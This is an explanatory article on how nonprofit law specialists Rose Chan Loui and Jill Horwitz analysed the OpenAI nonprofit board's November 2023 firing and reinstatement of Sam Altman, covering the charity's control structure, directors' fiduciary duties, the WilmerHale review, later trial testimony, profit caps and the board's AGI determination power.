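# Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz on the OpenAI board's firing and reinstatement of Sam Altman

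## The firing, the reinstatement and the charity that controlled OpenAI

Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz are American specialists in nonprofit law. With Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, they wrote a legal analysis of how the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and agreed five days later to take him back. Legally, the directors who fired Altman were running a charity, although most people followed the story as a fight over a technology company. That company was part of a chain of businesses that the charity had set up and still controlled.

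Chan Loui spent decades advising nonprofits and handling tax disputes, and is now the founding executive director of the Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits at UCLA's law school. Horwitz is the centre's founding faculty director. According to UCLA School of Law, she led work for more than a decade on the American Law Institute's *Restatement* of the law of charitable nonprofits, the first on its subject. A restatement is a reference work that sets out and clarifies the rules of a legal field. Horwitz held a chair in law and medicine at UCLA when the analysis came out, and has since moved to Northwestern Pritzker School of Law.

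Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz wrote the two main texts together. "Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries: The Saga of OpenAI" appeared in the journal *Tax Notes Federal* on 8 January 2024. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a shorter post based on that article, followed on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog on 5 March. Chan Loui alone wrote a newspaper column, *OpenAI's structure raises questions about protecting its charitable mission*, for the *Daily Journal* in August 2024. That November she gave a long interview to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, and she returned three times in 2025 as OpenAI's plans changed. She and Horwitz wrote an opinion piece, *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, for Bloomberg Law in February 2025.

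Neither Chan Loui nor Horwitz seems to have commented publicly during the crisis. The Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits keeps a dated list of its members' writings and press remarks, and the first entry on OpenAI is their January 2024 article, which they wrote when the outcome was already known.

### A charity with a company underneath

In American law, a charity must devote its money and property to a public purpose. It may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to owners, so it has no owners in the usual sense and issues no shares. In return for accepting this restriction and meeting other conditions, it is exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code.

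In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out. The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had no shareholders to do this. Its bylaws, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, let a majority of the directors add or remove directors, so the board chose its own members. During the crisis Alexander Reid, a partner at the law firm BakerHostetler, told Reuters that only judges or state attorneys general could force the board of such a nonprofit to step down. The firm repeated his remark in *Forcing Change in OpenAI Board Membership, Governance Could Be Difficult, Reid Says* (2023).

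Charities can own businesses, and many do. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Chan Loui gives the example of a spaghetti factory. Because the factory is unrelated to the charity's purpose, the charity pays tax on the profits and spends the rest on that purpose. When a company's work does relate to the purpose, the charity has another reason to keep it as an affiliate. Alliance for Justice's *OpenAI and the Pairing of Charities with For-Profit LLCs* explains that overseeing the operation gives the charity some control over what the company does.

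OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose founding certificate commits it to AI research for the public's benefit. By 2019 it had raised about $130 million in donations towards a goal of $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure it knew of would let it raise that much money while still serving its mission. It therefore created its own structure, made up of four entities.

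At the top stayed the original charity, OpenAI, Inc., which this account calls the nonprofit. Its board is the board in the story.

The next entity down was OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit owned outright. In a limited partnership, limited partners put in money and a general partner runs the business. OpenAI GP LLC was the general partner of the entity below it and the manager of the one below that. Tax lawyers call it a "disregarded entity", meaning that the tax authorities treat it as part of its owner. Chan Loui described it as simply the means by which the nonprofit controlled everything underneath.

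The third entity was the limited partnership, OpenAI LP. The nonprofit, the employees and some early investors held interests in it, and in 2019 it already employed most of OpenAI's staff, around 100 people. Its first investors included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who was then a director of the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting a cap on their returns and putting OpenAI's mission ahead of their financial stake.

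The operating company, OpenAI LLC, was at the bottom of the structure. The partnership held the majority of it, and Microsoft invested in it. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz quote its operating agreement, which also contained a blunt warning about risk and advised an investor to view the money "in the spirit of a donation".

So the nonprofit exercised control through the general partner, while outside investors put money in at the two lower levels and gained no power over the board. The actual structure was probably more complicated. Chan Loui thought that newer investors had come in through further subsidiaries that outsiders could see little of. OpenAI has since restructured the lower part of the chain. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a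 stated public good alongside shareholders' returns.

### What Microsoft held

In their March 2024 post, the three authors call Microsoft a "minority owner" of the operating company, a description that was already out of date. OpenAI's website had used the same words until December 2023. On Friday 8 December, Britain's competition authority said it was gathering information on the partnership, and over that weekend OpenAI changed the description to "minority economic interest", according to a Financial Times report excerpted in OODA Loop's *How Microsoft’s multibillion-dollar alliance with OpenAI really works*. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours about the correction. She said Microsoft had only a profits interest, a right to a share of the profits without ownership or control, and that she and her colleagues thought OpenAI made the change in response to inquiries from antitrust authorities.

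A Microsoft spokesperson likewise said that the company "does not own any portion of OpenAI", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft’s answer to OpenAI inquiry* (2023). Microsoft's share of OpenAI's financial returns is less clear, since the contract is confidential. The Los Angeles Times reported that Microsoft would receive almost half of the returns until it had recouped its investment, up to a cap. Windows Central's *OpenAI sneaks out website update, no longer lists Microsoft as minority owner* gives the share as up to 49 percent, and Chan Loui's column gives it as 40 percent.

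The correction, if anything, helps Chan Loui and Horwitz's argument, because a company with no ownership stake had even less formal standing to tell a charity's board what to do. But it did not settle the matter for the regulators, because the British test for a merger also covers "material influence", which a company can have without owning a stake.

### From 17 November 2023 to 8 March 2024

In June 2023 Altman described the structure as a safeguard. "The board can fire me," he said, adding that he thought this was important. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* lists three directors who left that year: Hoffman in January, the technology executive Shivon Zilis in March and the former congressman Will Hurd in July. That left six directors, three of whom worked at OpenAI: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo,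 chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

On Friday 17 November the board met without Brockman and removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. Toner later spoke of "all four of us who fired him" (Fortune 2024), confirming that she, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley made the decision. They were four of the six directors, and the bylaws required only a majority.

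In its public statement, OpenAI (2023) said that the board had concluded after a review that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this was hindering the board's ability to do its job. OpenAI gave no other reason and no examples. In the first sentence, it named the charity that had acted, OpenAI, Inc., and described it as "the 501(c)(3) that acts as the overall governing body". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman was to lose the chair and keep his job, but he quit the same day. O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, reported Brockman's statement that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened".

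Microsoft, which had put about $13 billion into OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. The directors had not consulted it and did not have to. Over the next few days, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, joined other investors in pressing the board to reverse the decision.

The directors spent the weekend in negotiations. Murati pushed to rehire Altman and Brockman in different roles, but the board instead replaced her with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. By Monday 20 November, more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed a letter saying they would quit unless the board resigned and reinstated both men, Confino (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. Windows Central puts the workforce at 770, but on either count more than nine in ten had signed.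 Sutskever, one of the four who had fired Altman, now backed his return.

The threat was credible because the employees could move to Microsoft. Nadella had committed to hiring Altman, and he said publicly that Microsoft would welcome anyone else who wanted to leave OpenAI. Staff had reportedly received assurances that there were jobs for them. Nadella also told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad" and asked for changes in how OpenAI was governed.

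None of this had legal force over the board. Neither the signatories nor Microsoft could vote a director out. Some directors left under a deal they had negotiated, and no court or attorney general had ordered them to.

OpenAI announced that deal, an agreement in principle, early on Wednesday 22 November, Fortune (2023) reported. Altman would return as chief executive under a new initial board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. According to CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board*, D'Angelo had reportedly played a major role in the talks. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

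Altman's return became official a week later, on 29 November, according to *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (Metz, 2023). Altman and Taylor gave further details in messages to staff that OpenAI published. Murati went back to her old post, and Brockman to running the company alongside Altman. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board. The new directors promised an independent review of the events, and in December they chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Altman did not get his board seat back until 8 March 2024, when OpenAI (2024) announced his return together with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart.

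| Date | Directors of the nonprofit |
|---|---|
| Morning of 17 November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| Evening of 17 November 2023 | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| 29 November 2023 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo |
| 8 March 2024 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Simo, Altman |

Of the four people who had fired Altman, only D'Angelo was still a director when Altman rejoined. Chan Loui wrote in her August column that people perceived the new members as friendlier to Altman. The charity had not changed legally. It had the same certificate and purpose, and it still owned the general partner.

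## Whom the board had to serve, and whether firing Altman served it

Chan Loui and Horwitz's defence of the directors starts from that certificate. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, the March 2024 post they wrote with Aprill, they reason roughly like this:

1. The nonprofit's founding certificate states a charitable purpose.
2. The directors owe their fiduciary duties, meaning their legal duties of care and loyalty, to the nonprofit in light of that purpose. They do not owe them to investors, staff or the chief executive.
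3. The investors and employees who held stakes in the partnership had agreed in writing that the nonprofit's board would govern it, in accordance with the purpose.
4. A board that cannot supervise its chief executive cannot know whether the company is pursuing the purpose.
5. The directors who fired Altman "seemed to be concerned" about their growing inability to supervise him. If so, they "were acting responsibly".

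Chan Loui and Horwitz leave the fourth step mostly unstated, although a lot depends on it. Directors learn about the organisation's work from the people who run it, above all the chief executive, rather than by watching it themselves.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, described the job in much the same way in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI. He told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees the staff but does not manage the work, and that one of its main tasks is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. He said directors may properly dismiss a chief executive if they conclude that person is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony was fairly standard.

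In October 2024, Horwitz told the Associated Press that when a nonprofit and a for-profit run a venture together and their interests clash, the charity's purpose has to prevail every time (Beaty, 2024, *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*). She said that ensuring this is "the job of the board first", and then of regulators and courts. But directors can only apply this rule to conflicts they know about, so they need reliable information.

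Chan Loui and Horwitz's conclusion depends on the directors having acted because they could not supervise Altman, and not because of, say, a personal quarrel. The directors had explained very little in public when the paper was written. It also seems fair to ask for some factual basis, since a board that sincerely distrusts its chief executive for no good reason does little good for the charity.

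### The wording of the purpose

OpenAI has changed the purpose in its certificate at least once. The three authors quote it as "to provide for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology was to benefit the public, and the nonprofit would seek to open-source it "when applicable". Beaty quotes the text from OpenAI's incorporation slightly differently, as providing "funding for" this work.

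The later wording defines the purpose as an outcome, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". It is quoted in Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Neither quotation shows when the wording changed. The three authors may have been quoting a certificate that OpenAI had already replaced, so it is unclear which text bound the directors in November 2023.

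The difference between the two wordings probably matters little for the firing. Neither mentions returns to investors, and a board would need honest information to pursue either. Contracts lower in OpenAI's corporate structure also put the mission first. In a follow-up letter, Not for Private Gain described OpenAI LLC's operating agreement as changing the usual duties of a company's managers so that their first duty was to the charitable mission.

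### What Delaware law asks of a charity's directors

The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and *Oberly v. Kirby*, decided by the state's Supreme Court in 1991, is a leading Delaware case on the duties of people who run a charity. It arose from a family feud. Fred M. Kirby set up a charitable foundation in 1931, whose members elected its directors. From 1973 his grandson, also called Fred, was the only member, and he and his three siblings were the directors.

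In 1984 Fred secretly made his wife and four children members. When his siblings found out two years later, they tried to replace the new members with themselves by changing the bylaws. Fred's family then voted the siblings off the board. The siblings sued, and Delaware's attorney general joined them and also challenged a deal in which the foundation had exchanged its shares in Alleghany, a company Fred chaired, for shares in American Express. Fred won on every point.

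The judges held that people who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", because a charity exists for a limited purpose. They have no power to do anything that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals or jeopardises the assets. But the judges applied standards close to those for business corporations, which are looser than those for trustees. Trust law almost entirely forbids trustees to make deals in which they have a personal interest, while corporate law allows such a deal if independent directors approve it or a court finds it fair. As with a company, a court may not second-guess the wisdom of a charity's decisions.

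Much of this favours the directors who fired Altman. Fred owed a fiduciary duty only to the foundation, not to the fellow directors he removed, and Altman and Brockman were also fellow directors of the people who removed them. The judges looked for financial harm to the charity or personal gain for Fred, and three of the four people who fired Altman held no equity in OpenAI. The judges did not treat Fred's tightening of his family's control as disloyal in itself. By that reasoning, voting partly to keep a board seat would not by itself have breached a director's duty. The cases differ in one respect, because Fred removed his siblings in his role as a member who elected directors, and OpenAI's nonprofit had no separate body of members to elect its board.

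It is harder to argue that the directors met their duty to protect the charity's assets. The for-profit was worth a reported $80 billion to $90 billion, and within three days of the firing nearly all its employees had threatened to leave. A critic could say that the directors put the charity's main asset at risk without realizing it.

### What the directors were worried about

The directors gave their reason twice in November 2023, before the three authors had published anything. They first announced that Altman had lacked candour. Two days later, they stated that his behaviour and lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. This second statement closely matches the authors' condition.

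The WilmerHale review supports it too. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, the journalist Ronan Farrow says the directors who had fired Altman demanded the review as a condition of leaving. The lawyers went through more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the full findings. WilmerHale had concluded that the November announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", and that a loss of trust between the board and Altman led to the firing. According to OODAloop (2024), Taylor, the new chair, told reporters the review also found that the old board had "acted in good faith".

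OpenAI's new board released this summary on the day it gave Altman his seat back. The board had little reason to flatter the people who had fired him, so the findings in their favour carry some weight. But those findings concern what the directors believed, and OpenAI did not state in the summary whether Altman had in fact misled anyone.

WilmerHale also found that the board did not fire Altman over worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the company's finances, the speed of its work or what it had told investors and customers. The three authors defended the firing as a response to failed supervision, so the finding does not undermine their defence, though it would be a serious problem for anyone who defended the firing as a response to dangerous AI.

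Most of the detail came out at the 2026 trial, though Toner had already told part of her story in a 2024 podcast. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that in video testimony she described a "pattern of behavior" involving "honesty and candor" rather than a single decisive act. She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. This did not surprise her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, and she took it as a sign that Altman "was not motivated" to help the directors with their oversight. Zilis, who had left the board eight months before the firing, testified that all the directors had voiced "extreme concern" about not being told of the release beforehand. Musk's lawyers represented Zilis, but she and Toner agree that the board was not told.

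Lopatto and Robertson (2026) describe two more episodes that came up in court. Altman had not been entirely candid with the board about his interests in an OpenAI startup fund. And after Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI, Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner resign, which that director denied. The second episode can support either side. If Altman invented the remark, he was misleading one director about another to change the board that supervised him. But the episode also gave Toner a personal grievance.

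Murati's testimony connects candour with safety. She said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). This need not contradict WilmerHale, because a director can have no particular fear of a model and still be unable to rely on what the chief executive says about how staff checked it. Schizer, asked to assume similar facts, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

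McCauley came closest to stating Chan Loui and Horwitz's fourth step. She told the court that the structure was meant to resist investor pressure but depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice.

Altman disputes this account. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board". Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and Murati called her concerns "completely management related", which would make them grounds for firing the head of any company, charitable or not. Still, the directors gave essentially the same reason in 2023 and 2026, and the lawyers hired by their successors accepted it as the real one. Chan Loui and Horwitz's condition is very likely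 true of what worried the directors. Whether Altman meant to mislead them is less certain, though several people in different positions described similar conduct.

### How carefully they acted

According to *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, directors have a duty of care as well as a duty of loyalty to the purpose, and courts defer to directors who meet both. Andrew Steinberg, a nonprofit lawyer at the firm Venable, told Beaty that regulators care most about a nonprofit board's process, and less about whether it made the best decision.

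Critics of the firing have mostly attacked the process, where the directors' defense is weaker. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry, or given Altman a chance to respond.

Sutskever largely conceded the point in an October 2025 deposition, calling the process "rushed" and blaming the board's inexperience. He had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not checked several of the stories with the people they were about, and he did not recall the directors discussing doing so. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

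This is awkward for the three authors, who credit the directors with fulfilling their duties by "assessing whether Altman was managing the company to advance its legal purposes". The directors worried that they could not make that assessment, which was a good reason to investigate, but they seem to have investigated rather little.

The secrecy before the vote has a reasonable defence. Sutskever said he kept the memo from Altman because Altman would have found a way to make the discussions "disappear". Toner accused Altman of manipulating the board's processes. Directors who believed this had good reason not to give him a week's notice.

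How little the board explained afterwards is harder to defend. Brockman testified that he learned of his removal from the board in an eight-minute call and was given no reason (Lopatto, 2026). Nadella, who could not get details either, told the court that the board had seemed to him "sort of amateur city" (Lopatto, 2026). In their letter, employees attacked "the process" and claimed that it had "undermined our mission and company".

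Murati's role shows how little the directors had prepared. On 16 November the four of them signed a document that dismissed Altman and made her interim chief executive. But Toner testified that Murati did not want the post unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, and that she never told her team how much her complaints had contributed to it. According to Field, Toner said Murati was waiting to see how the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati objected that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Toner may well be right about her, but the directors' plan depended on someone whose public support they did not have.

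AIChief's *Still Watching Tasha McCauley's Deposition?*, a short rewrite of a post by The Verge, describes a reporter's impression from Toner's and McCauley's testimony that the board followed bad legal advice. According to the same article, the evidence had not established whether the board took any legal advice about the dismissal.

None of this makes the firing unlawful. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", so the directors could also have kept him and insisted on better information. The authors' word "responsibly" fairly describes what the directors were trying to do but overstates how well they prepared.

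### Whether closing the company could serve the purpose

After the firing, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever, who was there, recalled in his deposition that she had put it even more directly. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that moment his answer was "definitely" no. Murati had a similar impression of the whole board. She texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi".

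As a statement about charities, Toner's reply is less strange than it sounds. A charity that owns a spaghetti factory has no duty to keep making spaghetti. The three authors accept that a board may even dissolve the charity, provided the assets stay in charitable use and the board follows the bylaws and state law, which usually means notifying regulators.

But OpenAI's for-profit was also the charity's main means of doing its work. Whether the charity could do without it depends on how its purpose is worded. If the purpose is to provide for AI research, development and distribution, the charity would struggle to fulfil it after losing almost all its researchers. If the purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, closing the company could in principle be the right choice, provided the directors had grounds to think that its continued work made a good outcome less likely. They had not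 given such grounds in public, and WilmerHale found that safety concerns had not driven the firing. Being unable to trust a chief executive is a good reason to replace that person, but a much weaker reason to let the whole organisation collapse.

There was also the practical objection that OpenAI's collapse would probably not have stopped its employees' work, since many would have carried on at Microsoft, whose directors answer to shareholders.

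## Why legal control of the company did not hold

On 17 November 2023 the directors had every formal power they needed. Five days later they had reversed their decision and given up most of their seats, though nobody had legally overruled them. In her August 2024 column, Chan Loui examines five features that OpenAI advertised as protecting its mission and asks whether they could work when so many people had a financial stake in the company. The nonprofit controlled the for-profit through the general partner, its directors had to serve the charitable purpose, most of them had to be independent, investors' and employees' returns were capped, and the board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI. Chan Loui returned to these features that November in her interview with 80,000 Hours.

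### Control through the general partner

The general partner was meant to let the board direct the company regardless of who invested in it. Legally, this arrangement worked when the board fired Altman, since his dismissal took effect the same day.

But the board's control through the general partner did not extend to the people and suppliers the company depended on. Employees could leave, and Microsoft provided the computing. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that Altman told an interviewer OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, write that much of Microsoft's investment was cloud computing rather than cash. They cite a report from the day after the firing that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the latest $10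 billion. Microsoft apparently still held much of that money while it pressed the board to change its mind.

Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that most charities she had seen with a for-profit company owned all or nearly all of the company. In her example of a charity that owns a spaghetti factory, the profit "goes straight up to the parent". If that charity fires the factory's manager and sales collapse, the charity bears the loss, and no outside investor has a reason to fight the decision. At OpenAI, she said, there was so much outside money that it "completely engulf[ed]" the nonprofit.

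Fried and Reiter write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that they know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with controllers whose mission is sharply at odds with profit: OpenAI, its rival Anthropic, and Ben & Jerry's. Mission-minded owners also control Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, but those companies have no outside investors. Hershey has outside investors, but the trust that controls it needs Hershey's profits to run a school, so its interests are much the same as theirs.

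### A duty without staff or money

The other protections depend on the directors' duty to the purpose. Unless directors fulfil that duty, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz write in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, "even the most carefully thought-out structures are for naught". The duty seems to have had some effect in 2023, since four directors acted on a concern closely related to it.

A duty does not provide anyone to do the work, though. OpenAI had moved the nonprofit's employees down to the for-profit, and Chan Loui thought the nonprofit might have "an employee or two" left. Nadella testified in 2026 that he had not known of any full-time staff there before March of that year, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM.'*

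The nonprofit also had little money of its own. Its 2022 filing with California's attorney general showed about $19 million in cash, savings and cash investments. Chan Loui compares this with the company's reported value of $80 billion to $90 billion, which is more than 4,000 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, because the $19 million leaves out the nonprofit's interest in the company. Not For Private Gain's *November update* puts that interest at about 2 percent, based on 2023 reporting, plus the right to all profits above the caps. Two percent of the company would have been worth $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion on paper, but the board could not pay anyone with it. If Microsoft had withdrawn its roughly $13 billion, the nonprofit's cash would have replaced about 0.15 percent of it.

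The board was partly responsible for its lack of help, though, since $19 million is plenty to pay for a few staff and a good law firm.

### Who counted as independent

The terms OpenAI published in 2019 dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

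Chan Loui objected that OpenAI's definition of independence considered only equity in OpenAI. A director could own part of a business that traded with OpenAI, or share in Microsoft's profits interest, and still qualify as independent. Musk's lawsuit alleged that Altman had significant interests in companies with profitable OpenAI contracts. If so, she wrote, Altman did not need equity in OpenAI to have an interest in its profitability.

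The definition also made the 2023 board look more independent than it was. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI, but Altman, the chief executive, held no equity and so counted as an independent member of the board that supervised him. The three directors who did not work there were only half the board, so they could not have fired Altman without the vote of Sutskever, an employee.

In February 2025 Chan Loui and Horwitz proposed a stricter test for the board of a nonprofit separated from the company, requiring that more than half of the directors have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners. The 2023 board would have failed it. Even this test might miss some conflicts. Fan and Nguyen describe the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies with money from Microsoft and other outsiders and held about $325 million in assets by 2023. Altman controlled the fund until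 2024. He reportedly had no financial interest in it, but he had power over which start-ups received money.

### How much investors could earn

The cap was supposed to send any very large profits to the nonprofit, but Chan Loui doubted that it was low enough to do so. In the interview she calculated that 100 times Microsoft's $10 billion would be $1 trillion, and said the nonprofit would have to wait until investors had been paid on that scale. In her column she noted that shares in Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, had risen about 30-fold in five years, and that some people wondered whether 100 times was a cap at all.

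Her multiplication is right, but 100 is probably the wrong multiple for Microsoft. OpenAI's 2019 announcement applied the 100-times cap to the first round of investors. It said OpenAI negotiated the cap with each partner and expected lower multiples in later rounds, and Fortune (2024) described the terms the same way. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online forum post, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap on new investments. Microsoft invested its $10 billion two years later.

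Evidence from the Musk trial supports this. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in planning documents from early 2023, aimed for $92 billion on an investment of about $13 billion, or roughly seven times its money. The Next Web calls the figure a projection and reports that it would rise 20 percent a year from 2025. But the forum post cites earlier reports that OpenAI's caps would rise at the same rate from the same year, so the $92 billion was quite possibly Microsoft's cap. At that rate, it would double about every four years and pass $1 trillion after 14 increases.

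So Chan Loui probably overstated how far the nonprofit was from getting anything, at least in the early years, but her broader doubt holds up better. Microsoft's returns alone were capped at $92 billion, more than the whole company was worth in late 2023. A cap also does little to change an investor's behaviour until the investor gets near it, because someone who can still make several times their money wants the company to be profitable, much as an ordinary shareholder does.

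The November events did not test the profit cap because, as far as Chan Loui knew, OpenAI had no net profits to distribute. In 2024, new investors asked OpenAI to remove the cap, which was better evidence of whether it mattered. "They think that cap is real, because they want to remove it," she said. OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

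### Who would decide that AGI had arrived

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft covered only technology short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI. This arrangement was meant to keep the most powerful technology out of investors' hands. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the board's power as still in place in September 2025, when a declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI would have ended Microsoft's existing licences and other commercial terms.

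There is no general agreement on what AGI is, so a lot would depend on the directors' judgement. Chan Loui noted that the academic and policy directors, who "arguably had the expertise" to judge whether OpenAI had reached AGI or was developing it safely, had left. She did not name them, but the description fits Toner best. Sutskever had also lost his seat. OpenAI later restored some of this expertise, and by November 2024 its nine directors included a machine-learning researcher.

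She also pointed out that Microsoft would gain from a late declaration of AGI, because its share of the profits stopped at that point. The nonprofit had an incentive to declare early, because everything after that, she told 80,000 Hours, would belong to it. So the nonprofit would not have been a neutral judge either, and Microsoft would have had good reason to contest an early declaration.

Nobody tried to use this power in November 2023, and the board probably could not have used it successfully. Microsoft would have lost its licences after a declaration, which would have hurt it much more than the removal of a chief executive it liked, and the directors could not make even that removal last a week.

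### What the employees stood to lose

The staff letter did more than any investor's phone call to make the board's position untenable. The three authors think the letter "may have meant more" if its signers had not had an interest in cashing in on OpenAI's valuation. Chan Loui said more bluntly in the interview that of course the employees wanted Altman back, "because they all have an interest in the for-profit".

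*Amoral Drift* reports that OpenAI's employees had had few chances to sell their equity. After the firing, outside investors started pulling out of deals to buy it and were considering valuing OpenAI at zero. In February 2024, OpenAI completed a deal that let employees sell equity to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. An employee who signed the letter that Monday was therefore also trying to rescue a payout that might have been only months away.

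This does not show that money was the main motive. Murati and Sutskever both signed even though they had supplied much of the case against Altman, so people could sign without having much faith in him. Many employees probably also believed that the board had acted incompetently, and there was some evidence that it had. But the letter is weak evidence that the firing was bad for the charity's purpose, because people with that much at stake had reason to sign it either way.

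### Whether a charity that needs money can use its power

The nonprofit needed other people's money to do its work, and those people could stop paying. This is a serious objection to blaming any of what happened on greed or bad drafting. On this view, a power that drives the money away is of little use, however clearly the documents grant it. OpenAI made a version of this argument in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, published in December 2024, which said that investors wanted to back it but needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" at this scale.

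Chan Loui had accepted much of this a month earlier. When Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, said that OpenAI would have become irrelevant if it had relied on donations, she called that "absolutely right". She added that if investors refused to put in more money unless the nonprofit gave up control, "from that perspective" the nonprofit could not continue to pursue its purpose. OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion from investors who could demand it back if the company did not restructure within two years.

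In some of this, Chan Loui was working out what the board might tell a regulator, and she was open to counterarguments. Wiblin asked whether other investors might accept a capped return even if Microsoft would not. He also suggested that the nonprofit could sell 1 percent of the company, which would have raised about $1.6 billion at the $157 billion valuation then, and hire its own staff. She found the idea about other investors interesting but still thought the existing structure could not continue.

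Three months later, writing with Horwitz, Chan Loui was much less accommodating. They argued that investors' dislike of the nonprofit's constraints was unlikely to persuade a court that the charity's purpose had become impracticable, because that purpose is "to protect humanity, not to win the race to achieving AGI".

The two positions are easier to reconcile because they rely on different wordings of the nonprofit's purpose. In November, Chan Loui quoted the older wording, about funding AI research, a purpose the nonprofit could hardly serve if the money stopped. In February, she and Horwitz quoted the later wording, which does not require OpenAI to build the most advanced system. If the later wording governs, they have a good answer to the claim that the nonprofit had to give up control.

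It is less convincing as an answer to the practical problem. Chan Loui had also told 80,000 Hours that this nonprofit mattered because it was inside a company developing AI, and that grant-making could not replace that position. But the position is valuable only while the company is one of the leaders. A board that uses its power and loses its staff and computing power as a result may still be faithful to its purpose, but it will have much less influence over how anyone builds AGI.

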